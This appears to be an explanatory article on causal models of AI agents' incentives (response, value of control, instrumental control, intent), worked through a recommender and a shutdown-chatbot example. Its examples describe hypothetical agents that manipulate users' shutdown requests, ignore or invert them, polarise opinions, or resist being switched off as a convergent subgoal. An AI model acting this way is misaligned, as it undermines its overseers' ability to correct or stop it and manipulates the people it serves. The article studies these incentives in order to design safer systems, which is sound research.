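# Causal definitions of influence and response for AI agents, and their use in designing safe systems

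## Causal models of an agent, and two small examples

An AI agent responds to an instruction if a different instruction would have led it to act differently. It influences a person or thing if a different action by the agent would have left that person or thing in a different state. An agent here is any system that behaves as though it were steering the world towards some goal. This definition comes from Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, in a post introducing their series on causality and safe AI. They want agents that influence the world for the better and respond appropriately to instructions, and they point out that influence and response are both causal concepts.

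Some agents can influence the instructions they receive. A chatbot, for example, talks to the people who decide whether to switch it off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires such an agent to fully follow the human's instructions and not to inappropriately influence the human. Either requirement is easy to meet without the other. A chatbot meets only the first if it stops whenever a user tells it to but has talked every user out of saying so. It meets only the second if it leaves the user's judgement alone but opens a new chat window when told to stop.

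Words like "fully" and "inappropriately" need precise definitions before anyone can design or test for them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, finds a precedent in the study of fair algorithms. Early definitions of fairness were statistical, and compared the predictions that different groups received. Later ones were causal, and depended on whether the decision would have changed if the applicant's race or gender had been different. Carey expects definitions of control to be causal too, since calling a system controllable presumably means that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what it does. In late 2020 Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group to study such questions with causal models.

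### Association, intervention and counterfactual

This research follows Judea Pearl's account of causality, which sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Carey illustrates them with a sprinkler and a lawn. W = 1 means the sprinkler is on, and G = 1 means the grass is healthy. The sprinkler is on half the time. Watered grass is healthy 90 per cent of the time, and dry grass 10 per cent.

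An associational question is about predicting one variable from the observed value of another. For example, if the grass is healthy, how likely is it that the sprinkler is on? The answer is P(W = 1 | G = 1) = 0.9, and a table of how often each combination occurs is enough to compute it.

An interventional question is about what happens if somebody sets a variable. We write do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside, overriding its usual causes. Suppose a gardener lays healthy turf. The probability that the sprinkler is on, P(W = 1 | do(G = 1)), is then only 0.5, because new turf does not affect a sprinkler. Turning on the sprinkler does affect the grass, so P(G = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 0.9. The table of frequencies cannot distinguish the two cases, but the direction of the arrow, W → G, does.

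A counterfactual question starts from what did happen and asks about an alternative. The sprinkler was on and the grass is healthy; would the grass have been healthy with the sprinkler off? Even a complete record of experiments with the sprinkler may not settle this, as two imaginary lawns show. On the first, 90 per cent of the grass is of a kind that thrives only when watered and 10 per cent of a kind that thrives only when dry. On the second, 80 per cent needs water, 10 per cent thrives whatever happens and 10 per cent dies whatever happens. Turn the sprinkler on and 90 per cent of the grass is healthy on either lawn; turn it off and 10 per cent is. But on the first lawn, grass that is healthy under the sprinkler must be the kind that needs water, so the chance that it would have done well without is zero. On the second, one healthy patch in nine is the hardy kind, and the chance is about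 0.11. (Carey's own percentages for the second lawn are 5, 90 and 5, which would make watered grass healthy 95 per cent of the time; 10, 80 and 10 keep the lawns in step.)

Answering the third kind of question requires a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent random input. On the lawn, the random inputs are the coin toss that sets the sprinkler and the kind of grass, which together determine everything else. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions alone. The symbol $Y_x$ stands for the resulting value of Y. To work out a counterfactual, one first uses the observations to narrow down the random inputs, then intervenes, then recomputes, as in the calculation for the two lawns. The graph of the model has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes.

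Hammond, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that the deterministic functions are often hard to establish in practice, which becomes a serious problem when the definitions are applied to trained systems. A reader of their post raised a different worry, about the choice of variables. Suppose a sensor turns on a sprinkler when it detects a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube that looks violet to him but is painted in a fine mix of red and blue, so the sensor doesn't register it and the grass dies. The owner was thinking of a different variable from the one the sensor measured. The reply under the post agrees that causality depends on a frame, namely the choice of variables, but adds that natural language has the same problem. That seems right, and it matters for what follows, where single letters stand for "the human's request" and "the user's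 opinion", and somebody has to decide what measurement each letter represents.

### Adding decisions and utilities

The causal model so far includes no agent with goals. Adding one draws on decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Carey recounts that Ronald Howard, James Matheson and others developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s. These are graphs with separate kinds of node for chance events, decisions and utility. They were designed to help people make decisions and included only the causal information needed for that. An ordinary influence diagram represents how a decision affects whatever is downstream of it, but does not define the effect of intervening on anything other than a decision.

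That is too little for questions about response, such as whether an agent would have acted differently on a different instruction, because these concern something upstream of the decision. In 2002, Philip Dawid proposed a fuller version with a deterministic function at every node except the decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory of incentives on that version.

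A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some variables are marked as an agent's decisions and others as its utility. Arrows into an ordinary variable come from its causes, while arrows into a decision come from what the agent can observe when it decides. The agent may ignore these observations. A structural causal influence model adds functions and probabilities to the diagram, except for the decision functions, which the agent chooses.

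A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its decisions based on what it observes. Once the policy is fixed, every variable has a function again, so the model is an ordinary structural causal model and the methods from the lawn example apply. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, or the expected sum of utilities if there are several utility variables. For example, suppose a gardener controls the sprinkler and has a utility of 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to turn the sprinkler on, which gives an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for leaving it off.

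Hammond and his co-authors distinguish interventions made before an agent chooses its policy from those made after. If somebody tells the gardener before changing the lawn, he may choose a different policy; otherwise he keeps the old one. Unless stated otherwise, do(X = x) means an intervention made after the policy is chosen, so the agent's rule stays the same and only its inputs or surroundings change.

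### The recommender

Carey's standard example of unwanted influence is a system that recommends posts and gets its reward from clicks. Its designers are happy for it to suit each user's interests, but they do not want it to polarise users to make their clicks easier to predict. In the simplest version, the system chooses between a political and an apolitical post, the post affects the user's opinion, and the post and opinion together determine the clicks.

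Carey leaves the functions open. Let D = 0 be a neutral post and D = 1 a political one, let the user's opinion be O = D, and let the clicks be

U = aD + 2O.

The graph has three arrows, D → O, O → U and D → U. The term 2O is what the system gains from a changed opinion. The number a is the appeal of the political post when the user's opinion stays the same. In one version a = 1, so the user somewhat enjoys such posts, and in the other a = −1, so the user finds them off-putting until their opinion changes. Click counts are relative to the neutral post, so a negative number means fewer clicks than that post gets.

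The political post is optimal in both versions, with 3 clicks in the first and 1 in the second. We can't tell from a record of posts and clicks how much of this comes through the opinion, because O and D always change together and the record gives only the total, a + 2. We need to know how many clicks there would be if the system showed the political post but the user kept the opinion that the neutral post would have left them with. This is a nested counterfactual, the value an outcome would take if one variable were set to what it would have been under a different decision. It is written $U_{O_d}$. To compute it, we first find $O_d$, the opinion under the alternative post d, then set the opinion to that value and recompute U with the actual post still in place. For d = 0, the opinion is 0 and the number of clicks is a.

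| | Neutral post | Political post | Political post, opinion as after the neutral post |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| a = −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without the change of opinion, the political post gets two fewer clicks in either version. In the first version, it still gets more clicks than the neutral post. In the second, it gets fewer, so the changed opinion is the only reason to show it.

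The nested counterfactual is most useful when people respond differently to the same change. With functions as simple as these, it can look like a longer way of writing O = 0. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is a student's test result if the lecture stays offline but the student attends as though it were online. Some students would stay at home if the lecture were online and others would still attend, so each student has their own value.

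### The chatbot

The second example, from Carey and Everitt, is a future, highly competent chatbot that is rewarded in training for the time people spend talking to it. Let L stand for the user's latent values, with L = 1 if talking to the bot is good for them and L = 0 if it is bad. The two values are equally likely, and the bot does not observe L.

The bot makes two decisions. It first chooses whether to manipulate the user, M = 1, or not, M = 0. The user then makes a request,

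H = M xor L,

where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. After seeing the request the bot makes its second choice, K, for "keep running". (Carey and Everitt write O, for "obey".) This fixes whether it does keep running: S = K, with S = 0 meaning shutdown. S and K have separate letters because in richer versions of the problem they can come apart, for instance when a bot has started copies of itself that go on running after it stops. Finally, the human's utility is

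U = S(2L − 1),

which is 0 if the bot shuts down, 1 if it runs for a user who benefits, and −1 if it runs for a user who does not.

If the bot does not manipulate the user, H = L, and the users who ask it to stop are exactly those who should. Manipulation reverses this, so that the only users who ask are those who should not. Half of all users still ask, so shutdown requests are no rarer than before.

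| What the bot does | M | K | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, obeys | 0 | H | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 1 | H | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of the request | 1 | 1 − H | 1/2 |
| Never stops | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always stops | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Carey and Everitt call the policy in the top row respect-obey. The policy in the second row is perfectly obedient but leaves the user worse off than any of the other four, which is why a second demand is needed. They call the third policy manipulate-invert. Under it, the bot confuses the user, knows that it has done so, and takes the right action by inverting the user's request. The user has no control but ends up exactly as well off as under respect-obey, so a score based on outcomes would not distinguish the two bots.

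In this example, U is the human's utility, which may differ from the bot's training objective. A bot that maximises conversation time has an objective closer to S, and its best policy is never to stop. It has no use for manipulation because it can ignore the request.

### Incentives and behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on the policy it actually follows, while its incentives depend on its objective and surroundings. Carey, Everitt and their co-authors define incentives by what all optimal policies have in common. The recommender has only one optimal policy, so this difference is easy to miss. A badly trained recommender might still show neutral posts, and would then leave opinions alone despite its incentive to change them.

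The chatbot may manipulate the user even when it has no incentive to. Suppose that somebody does train it on the human's utility. The best attainable expected value is 1/2, and two policies reach it, respect-obey and manipulate-invert. The bot's second choice depends on the user's request under both policies, but the bot manipulates only under manipulate-invert. The objective therefore gives it a reason to take account of what the user says, but no reason either to manipulate or to refrain.

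The bot makes two decisions, but most of the theory covers only one. Whether K should copy the request or reverse it depends on M. Carey handles this by fixing the rules for all decisions but one and examining the one that is left. Suppose a lock has the combination 9, 9. The agent has an incentive to get the second digit right if the first digit entered is a 9, but not if it is an 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever the second digit is. An incentive at one decision may therefore hold for all optimal choices of the other rules, for only some of them, or only when the rest of the policy is poor.

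Harm comes from behaviour, but one reason to study incentives is that they can be examined earlier. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes them as forces that shape behaviour and that can be studied without fully understanding a system's internal workings. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), makes the case using fairness audits. An auditor of a finished model chooses a fairness measure and computes it for that model. An auditor of a training procedure asks whether every optimal model the procedure could produce would violate the measure. The prediction is imperfect because it assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what serves its goal, as Carey, Langlois and their co-authors admit when they introduce the idea. Carey thinks systems trained on an explicit objective fit this assumption better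 than people do.

For shutdown, Carey and Everitt instead define what they want by behaviour. They argue that a behavioural definition is easier to test, since the tester needs no access to the agent's internals and need not assume that it maximises anything. Designers can use incentives to spot a possible problem before there is a system to observe, but they would catch the chatbot that manipulates for no reason only by looking at its behaviour.

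### What the arrows alone can settle

Designers often know which variables affect which others long before they know how large the effects are. A graphical criterion is a rule for determining whether an incentive is possible from the arrows of the diagram alone.

Take the graph X → D → U, in which an agent observes X and chooses D, and D alone fixes the utility. Could the agent need X? The only path from X to U runs through D. Once D is known, X carries no further information about U, and so the agent can pick the single best value of D and ignore X without loss. The general test behind this is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated, given some others, if those others block every path between them, and the two are then independent in every model with that graph. A known variable in the middle of a chain of arrows, like D here, blocks the chain. (Where two arrows meet head to head the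 rule is different, but this graph has no such place.)

Adding an arrow X → U creates a path that nothing blocks, so observing X may help the agent. If X is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 for guessing it correctly, its expected utility is 1 if it sees the coin and 1/2 if it doesn't. But the same graph fits U = D + X, where the agent should choose the largest D it can, whatever X is. Whether observing X helps therefore depends on the functions, which the graph doesn't specify.

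A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, the incentive is present in at least one model with that graph. Under the criterion just applied, an observation X is useless if it is d-separated from the utility U given the decision D and the other observations. This criterion was already known to be sound by 2021. *Agent Incentives* proved that it is complete for a single decision, a result that Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim reached independently. Completeness is harder to prove because an open path only shows that U may depend on X. If U = D + X, for example, U depends on X but the best decision does not, so the proof has to construct a model in which X changes what the agent should do.

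So a "no" from a sound criterion is final, but a "yes" only means "possibly" and gives no information about strength. The two versions of the recommender have the same three arrows, so any graphical criterion must give the same answer for both, even though the political post is worthwhile without a change of opinion in only one of them.

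## When an agent responds to an instruction

An observation is material if an agent that loses it can no longer do as well. To test this, delete the arrow from the observation X to the decision D, let the agent choose the best policy that remains, and compare. Write $V^*(M)$ for the highest expected utility attainable in a model M, and $M_{X \not\to D}$ for the same model without the arrow. Then X is material if

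$$V^*(M_{X \not\to D}) < V^*(M).$$

The size of the gap is the value of information of X, a concept that Ronald Howard introduced in 1966. To apply it to a variable the agent does not observe, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision and measure how much the agent gains from it. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, because the new arrow would then create a loop.

Suppose the chatbot never manipulates the user, so that H = L and K is the only decision left, with U = K(2L − 1). Obeying the request gives an expected utility of 1/2, as before. A bot that cannot see the request has to treat all users alike, so its expected utility is 0 whether it always runs, always stops or tosses a coin. The request is therefore material, and its value of information is 1/2.

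### The response incentive

An agent responds to an instruction if it would have acted differently had the user said something else. This is a causal property, whereas materiality concerns what the agent needs to observe. *Agent Incentives* defines response as follows. Let ε be a setting of all the random inputs in the model, D(ε) the decision the agent then makes, and $D_x(ε)$ the decision it would make under the intervention do(X = x). A policy responds to X if $D_x(ε) \neq D(ε)$ for some x and some ε. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

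Suppose a user benefits from the conversation (L = 1) and asks the bot to continue (H = 1). A cat then walks over the stop key, which is the intervention do(H = 0). The user's values have not changed, but an obedient bot stops, so its policy responds to H. The policy also responds to L, which the bot never observes, because a user with different values would have made a different request. Obeying is the only optimal policy here, so both H and L have a response incentive.

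*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defined an earlier concept, the observation incentive, which covered anything an agent would benefit from seeing. Carey and colleagues objected that this includes too much. A pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altimeter is broken beyond repair and altitude can no longer affect what the pilot does. They introduced the response incentive, which requires that the agent both can respond to a variable and has a reason to. In their lecture example, the lecturer would like to know which students will be ill before deciding whether to go online, but cannot. The lecturer does know the reviews of a recent paper, but they don't help with the decision. Of the three variables, only the number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive, because it is both available and useful.

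### Finding the incentive in the graph

The graphical criterion has three steps.

1. Find the useless observations with the d-separation test, given the decision and all the other observations. (Only utilities downstream of the decision count.)
2. Delete the arrows from these observations into the decision.
3. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in what is left. The graph permits a response incentive on X if and only if there is one.

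The check in the first step uses the rule for colliders, which are variables where two arrows meet head to head, like H in M → H ← L. A collider blocks a path unless we know its value or the value of something downstream of it. Suppose, for example, that a coin flip rather than the bot decides whether the user is confused. We can't infer anything about the user's values from the coin flip alone. But if we know that the user has asked to stop and then learn that they were confused, we can infer that they would benefit from going on.

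In the honest chatbot, the arrows are L → H → K → U and L → U. K blocks the path H → K → U, but nothing blocks H ← L → U, because the bot does not observe L. The arrow from the request H to the decision K therefore stays, and both H and L have directed paths to K. The graph permits a response incentive on each, and the calculation above confirms that both are present.

If we reward the bot for conversation time instead, with U = K, the arrow from L to U disappears. The request is then connected to the utility only through the decision, so we remove its arrow to the decision, and no path remains. We already know that this bot does best by never stopping, but the arrows alone show that some optimal policy ignores the request.

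### A bot that knows what the user wants

If we return to the human's utility but let the bot observe L directly as well as the request H, L blocks the path H ← L → U. L also blocks the path H → K ← L → U, which is open at the collider K. We can therefore delete the arrow from H to K, which removes the response incentive on the request. The policy K = L earns 1/2 without using the request, and no policy earns more.

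Obeying (K = H) still earns 1/2, so the objective gives the bot no reason to disobey, but the bot no longer prefers obeying to acting on L directly. The two policies differ only when the request does not match the values. After the cat has walked over the key, a bot that follows the request stops, while one that follows L carries on.

It is extreme to assume that the bot knows somebody's values perfectly, so suppose instead that its estimate of L is right 90 per cent of the time. Following the estimate earns 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. The table shows how much the request adds, assuming that errors in the estimate and the request are independent.

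| What the bot sees besides the request | How often the request is right | Best utility without the request | Best utility with it | Value of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate, 90% right | Always | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimate, 90% right | 80% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| L itself | Always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third row is troubling because the response incentive disappears even though the request still carries information about L and the graph still permits the incentive. When the estimate and the request disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the estimate is right, so the best policy is to follow the estimate every time. The bot's estimate of users' values need not be perfect for this to happen, only more accurate than users' requests.

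It can also disappear because the bot is mistaken. Suppose requests are always right, as in the second row, but the bot believes its own estimate is perfect. It would then see the request as redundant, so it might follow its estimate and earn 0.4 instead of 0.5. Carey similarly worries that systems that learn human values by observing people could ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions if their prior beliefs are even slightly wrong.

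### Why the criterion works

Soundness requires that if no path is left, some optimal policy does not respond to X. To prove this, *Agent Incentives* starts with any optimal policy. For the observations whose arrows we deleted, we pick one combination of values that actually occurs and have the agent act as though it always saw that combination. Once we know the decision and the remaining observations, the utility does not depend on the deleted ones. A decision that was best in the imagined context is therefore also best in the real one, so the new policy is still optimal. This policy uses only observations whose arrows remain, and X affects none of them, so the policy does not respond to X.

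We tested each observation given all the others and then dropped several at once, which is not always safe. For example, two identical thermometer readings are each useless given the other, but an agent that needs the temperature can't discard both. The proof can drop several at once because, under d-separation, if Y is separated from A given B and from B given A, then Y is separated from A and B together. The test would not drop either thermometer reading, because the graph shows them as two effects of one cause, and arrows alone cannot show that the copies are exact.

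Proving completeness requires constructing, for any graph where a path remains, a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. The general construction is long, but the chatbot with the confusing coin shows the main idea. Let the bot see both M and H, write the values as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and replace "xor" with multiplication, so H = M·L. Let U = K·L, which is 1 if the decision matches the user's values and −1 otherwise. The best policy is K = M·H = M²L = L, which always gives U = 1. Without M, the request H is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever L is, so the bot can achieve an expected utility of only 0.

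So M is material, but the bot doesn't yet respond to it, because flipping M also flips H and leaves the product the same. The bot needs to know about the confusion only to stop it from affecting the decision. To produce a response, the proof allows every variable a third value, 0, that M takes only under intervention. Setting M = 0 makes H = 0 for every user, so the bot's decision can no longer track L. Since it did track L before, the decision must change for at least one user, and so every optimal policy responds to M. Where the path has more colliders, the construction uses a chain of random signs. Each collider shows only whether two neighbouring signs agree, so the agent has to multiply its observations together to recover the last sign, which determines its utility together with its decision.

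Materiality and response incentives usually go together, but neither implies the other. With only the values −1 and 1, M is material but has no response incentive. The bot that sees both an exact request and L could just obey the request, so L is not material. Every optimal policy still responds to L, because changing L also changes the request.

### Responding without obeying

A bot that always does the opposite of what the user asks also responds to the request. This policy earns −1/2 when the user is thinking clearly, but it is the best choice of K under manipulate-invert. In both cases there is a response incentive on the request, which means only that the decision depends on the request.

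The definition is also weak because it requires a different decision for only *some* setting of the random inputs. A bot that obeys its users only between three and four in the morning still counts as responding to their requests. For safe shutdown, Carey and Everitt therefore use a separate condition, obedience, which concerns what the system does whenever somebody sets the request to "stop".

Checking for a response incentive on the stop request is still useful, because without one, at least one optimal policy ignores the request, and training could well produce that policy. Finding an incentive shows that optimal policies depend on the request, but not how, and it adds nothing to the agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) contrasts this with its own proposal, in which developers install a mechanism in a running assistant and then measure its effect on behaviour.

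### When responding is a fault

There are some variables we don't want an agent to respond to at all. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and therefore their grade. Gender affects none of these. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

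Gender is connected to accuracy by two paths. One runs through the prediction, which blocks it. The other passes through a collider at the prediction and back to the high school, which blocks it because the predictor observes the high school. We can therefore delete the arrow from gender to the prediction. The arrow from high school to the prediction stays, because high school is also connected to accuracy through education and grade, neither of which the predictor observes. The path from race through high school to the prediction therefore survives. The graph permits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though the predictor observes gender and not race.

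Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair if changing an applicant's sensitive attribute, such as race, would not change the probability of any decision about them. Formally, for an applicant with attribute a and observed information pa, and for every decision d and alternative attribute a′,

$$P(D_{a'} = d \mid pa, a) = P(D = d \mid pa, a).$$

*Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies violate counterfactual fairness if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. The proof has to deal with policies that are fair but still respond to the attribute, which is possible because fairness compares probabilities rather than individual decisions. For example, a predictor could toss a coin and give high marks to one race on heads and to the other on tails. Everybody has the same chance of high marks, so the predictor is counterfactually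 fair, but on any given toss, changing an applicant's race would change their result. The proof replaces an optimal policy that randomises with one that does not. Every decision that an optimal policy sometimes makes in a given situation must be optimal there, so the new policy can always take the first of these decisions in some fixed order and still be optimal. If the original policy was fair, the new one does not respond to the attribute.

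An older test by Kusner and colleagues shows only whether unfairness is possible, which requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision in the original graph. Race and gender both have such a path. A badly trained predictor could discriminate by gender, but doing so would not improve its accuracy in this cohort. But race has a response incentive, so better training would not remove the racial unfairness.

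*Agent Incentives* proposes removing the high school from the predictor's inputs, which removes the path from race. The high school was the only useful observation in this graph, so without it the predictor can do no better than make the same prediction for everybody. While the high school was an input, adding race would not have improved the predictions, and the graph ruled out any value of information for race. Now race may improve them, and an accurate predictor will use any new input that happens to be correlated with race. Value of information is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is unfair today, but it can warn a designer that the system would use sensitive information if it leaked into the inputs.

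Some people think that responding to a sensitive attribute is not always unfair. Carey recounts Silvia Chiappa's argument about admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they often applied to departments with lower admission rates. Chiappa holds that the college is not being unfair when gender affects admission through the applicant's own choice of department. The definition of a response incentive does not distinguish between the causal paths from an attribute to a decision, but Carey credits Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues with a criterion for incentives along particular paths.

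### Several decisions

With the combination lock, the incentive at one decision depended on the agent's rule for the other. Carey therefore distinguishes four claims about when an incentive is present, each of which implies the next: whatever the agent's other rules are, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy, optimal or not. For the full chatbot, which chooses both M and K, the response incentive on the request holds under every optimal policy, since both respect-obey and manipulate-invert use the request. But it does not hold for every rule the bot could follow at the other decision. If the bot confuses half its users at random and keeps no record of which, requests are just noise and it has no reason to respond to them.

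An analyst can rule out all four claims at once by replacing every other decision with a chance variable and applying the criterion for one decision. A negative result holds for every policy because a chance variable can behave like any rule.

To find which variables have value of information when there are several decisions, we delete useless arrows until none are left, repeating the check because deleting one arrow can make another useless. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed this method in 2000 and proved it sound. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that it is also complete for chance variables in soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This always holds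 for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done.

Their result does not cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. If a coin flip determines whether users are confused, seeing the coin is worth 1/2 to the bot. If the bot decides instead, a record of its decision M is worth nothing, because the bot can settle on confusing everyone and always invert the request. The criterion would still keep the arrow from M to K.

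Without that arrow, the chatbot's diagram is not soluble, because the bot must know its rule for M to tell whether to copy or invert the request. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies such diagrams. It shows that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion are necessary, and leaves open whether the others are. A designer working with an insoluble diagram may therefore face an arrow that no known criterion lets them delete, even though there is no known model in which it matters.

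## Influence used as a means to the agent's goal

The recommender gets more clicks by changing users' opinions. One way to define this kind of influence is by how much an agent would gain if it could set a variable however it liked. Ross Shachter introduced this idea in 1986 as the value of control. We let the agent choose its policy π and also a new function $g^X$ for the variable X, which may use only the direct causes and random input that X already has. Writing $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for an expected value under π, X has positive value of control if

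$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}].$$

When its users find political posts off-putting (a = −1), the recommender can get at most 1 click, by showing the political post. If it could set opinions directly, it would set O = 1, show the neutral post and get 2 clicks.

An agent can also gain by controlling its own sources of information. Suppose the honest chatbot's users make the right request only 80 per cent of the time, and the bot knows nothing else about them. Obeying then has an expected utility of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the bot could make every request match the user's values, this would rise to 0.5. The request therefore has value of control, even though it affects the utility only through the bot's own decision.

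*Agent Incentives* proves that the graphical criterion is sound and complete. To apply it, we first delete useless observations, as in the criterion for response incentives, and then look for a directed path from X to the utility. The deletion matters because a bot that already knows what its users want gains nothing from better requests.

Value of control is too broad, because it includes variables that the agent cannot influence. As Carey puts it, value of control considers only the agent's need to influence a variable and not its ability. Let P be the opinion a user held before opening the app, and let O = 1 if either P = 1 or the post is political. Half of users start with P = 1, and the recommender observes P. With a = −1, its best policy is to show neutral posts to users with P = 1, for 2 clicks each, and political posts to the others, for 1 click each, an average of 1.5. If all users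 had started with P = 1, the average would be 2. So P has positive value of control, even though the recommender cannot change an opinion the user held before opening the app.

Value of control can also miss influence that the agent already has. In the original recommender with a = 1, the political post gets 3 clicks, the most that any combination of post and opinion could get. Direct control over opinions would add no clicks, so their value of control is zero, even though 2 of the 3 clicks come from the changed opinion.

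### The instrumental control incentive

We can instead measure what the agent's actual influence on the variable contributes. *Agent Incentives* does this with the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, in which only X responds to an alternative decision d. Let pa be what the agent observes. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if some alternative d gives, for every optimal policy π\*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

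For the recommender, let d be the neutral post. In either version, the political post would get two fewer clicks if opinion stayed the same, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion in both. It has no such incentive on the earlier opinion P, because no post changes P.

Despite its name, an instrumental control incentive can exist even when the agent is not trying to change anything. Suppose the political post attracts 3 clicks by itself but the changed opinion loses 2, so U = 3D − 2O. The political post is still optimal, with 1 click, although it would get 3 if opinions did not change. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive.

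The incentive can also be to leave a variable alone. This happens when the chatbot's second rule is fixed so that it obeys (K = H), its reward is the human's utility, and its first decision is whether to manipulate. The bot gets 1/2 if it doesn't manipulate, but with that same decision it would get −1/2 if the requests were as they would be after manipulation. It therefore has an incentive on the request, to keep it accurate.

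If the same obedient bot is rewarded for conversation time and can also persuade every user to ask it to continue, it has an incentive to interfere with their requests. Half of the users would otherwise have told it to stop, so persuasion raises its expected reward from 1/2 to 1. A bot that ignored requests would gain nothing from persuasion, so making a bot obedient can give it an incentive to influence the people it obeys.

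### Reading it off the graph

A graph permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if there is a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. If no path leads from the decision to X, X takes the same value under every decision. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not change any utility. In either case the nested counterfactual equals the actual utility. The proof of completeness uses a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The agent does best with D = 1, which gives U = 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under D = 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, including U.

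We do not need to delete useless observations this time, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it.

The arrows must be causal. In the recommender, O always equals D, so we could delete the arrow O → U, write U = (a + 2)D, and predict the same opinions and clicks for every post. But the new diagram would have no path through opinion, so we would wrongly rule out the incentive. Carey uses a similar pair of diagrams to show why an older, weaker notion of a causal influence diagram is not enough for this definition.

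Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that advanced AI systems would pursue certain subgoals, such as surviving or acquiring computing power, because these help with many different final goals. Carey interprets such convergent instrumental goals as unwanted instrumental control incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to obtain beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off first, and all of these lie on paths from its decision to the coffee. If we ask for tea instead, the robot no longer needs beans but still has to avoid being switched off. The graphical criterion tests for an incentive in one model with one utility, so it can confirm that a given design avoids the incentive. It can't establish that a goal is convergent, because that is a claim about a great many models.

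### Intent

Both versions of the recommender have an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but only one chooses the political post because it changes opinion. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a definition of intention that separates such cases. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that outcome.

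The trolley problem illustrates this. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the loop variant, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever scores −1 in both cases. The definition tests for intention by supposing that the man gets hit whatever the bystander does. In the original case, leaving the lever alone would then mean six deaths, so the bystander still has a reason to pull it and did not intend the man's death. In the loop, the man's body would stop the trolley anyway, so leaving the lever alone would also score −1. The bystander would no longer have a reason to pull the lever, and so intended the man to be hit.

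Carey calls this additive intent, because we add the influence to a policy that lacks it. He also defines a subtractive version, in which we take the influence away from the policy that has it. Let π\* be the policy the agent follows and π′ a worse one that it could have followed. Intent to influence X by choosing π\* over π′ is

- additive if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{X_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$, so that the worse policy would catch up if X were as it is under π\*;
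- subtractive if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]$, so that the better policy would lose its lead if X were as it is under π′.

(An appendix in which Carey compares his definition with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's gives their condition with a strict inequality. That would matter in the loop, where the alternative only draws level.)

X can be a set of variables, as long as no smaller part of it satisfies the condition. This covers people who act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a donor, Alice, who wants to help people, impress her friends and save tax, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these. She intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she does not intend this, because the set still satisfies the condition without it.

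The table gives the clicks for the recommender's two versions and for two more in which post and opinion interact. The old opinion is the one held after a neutral post, and the new opinion is the one held after a political post.

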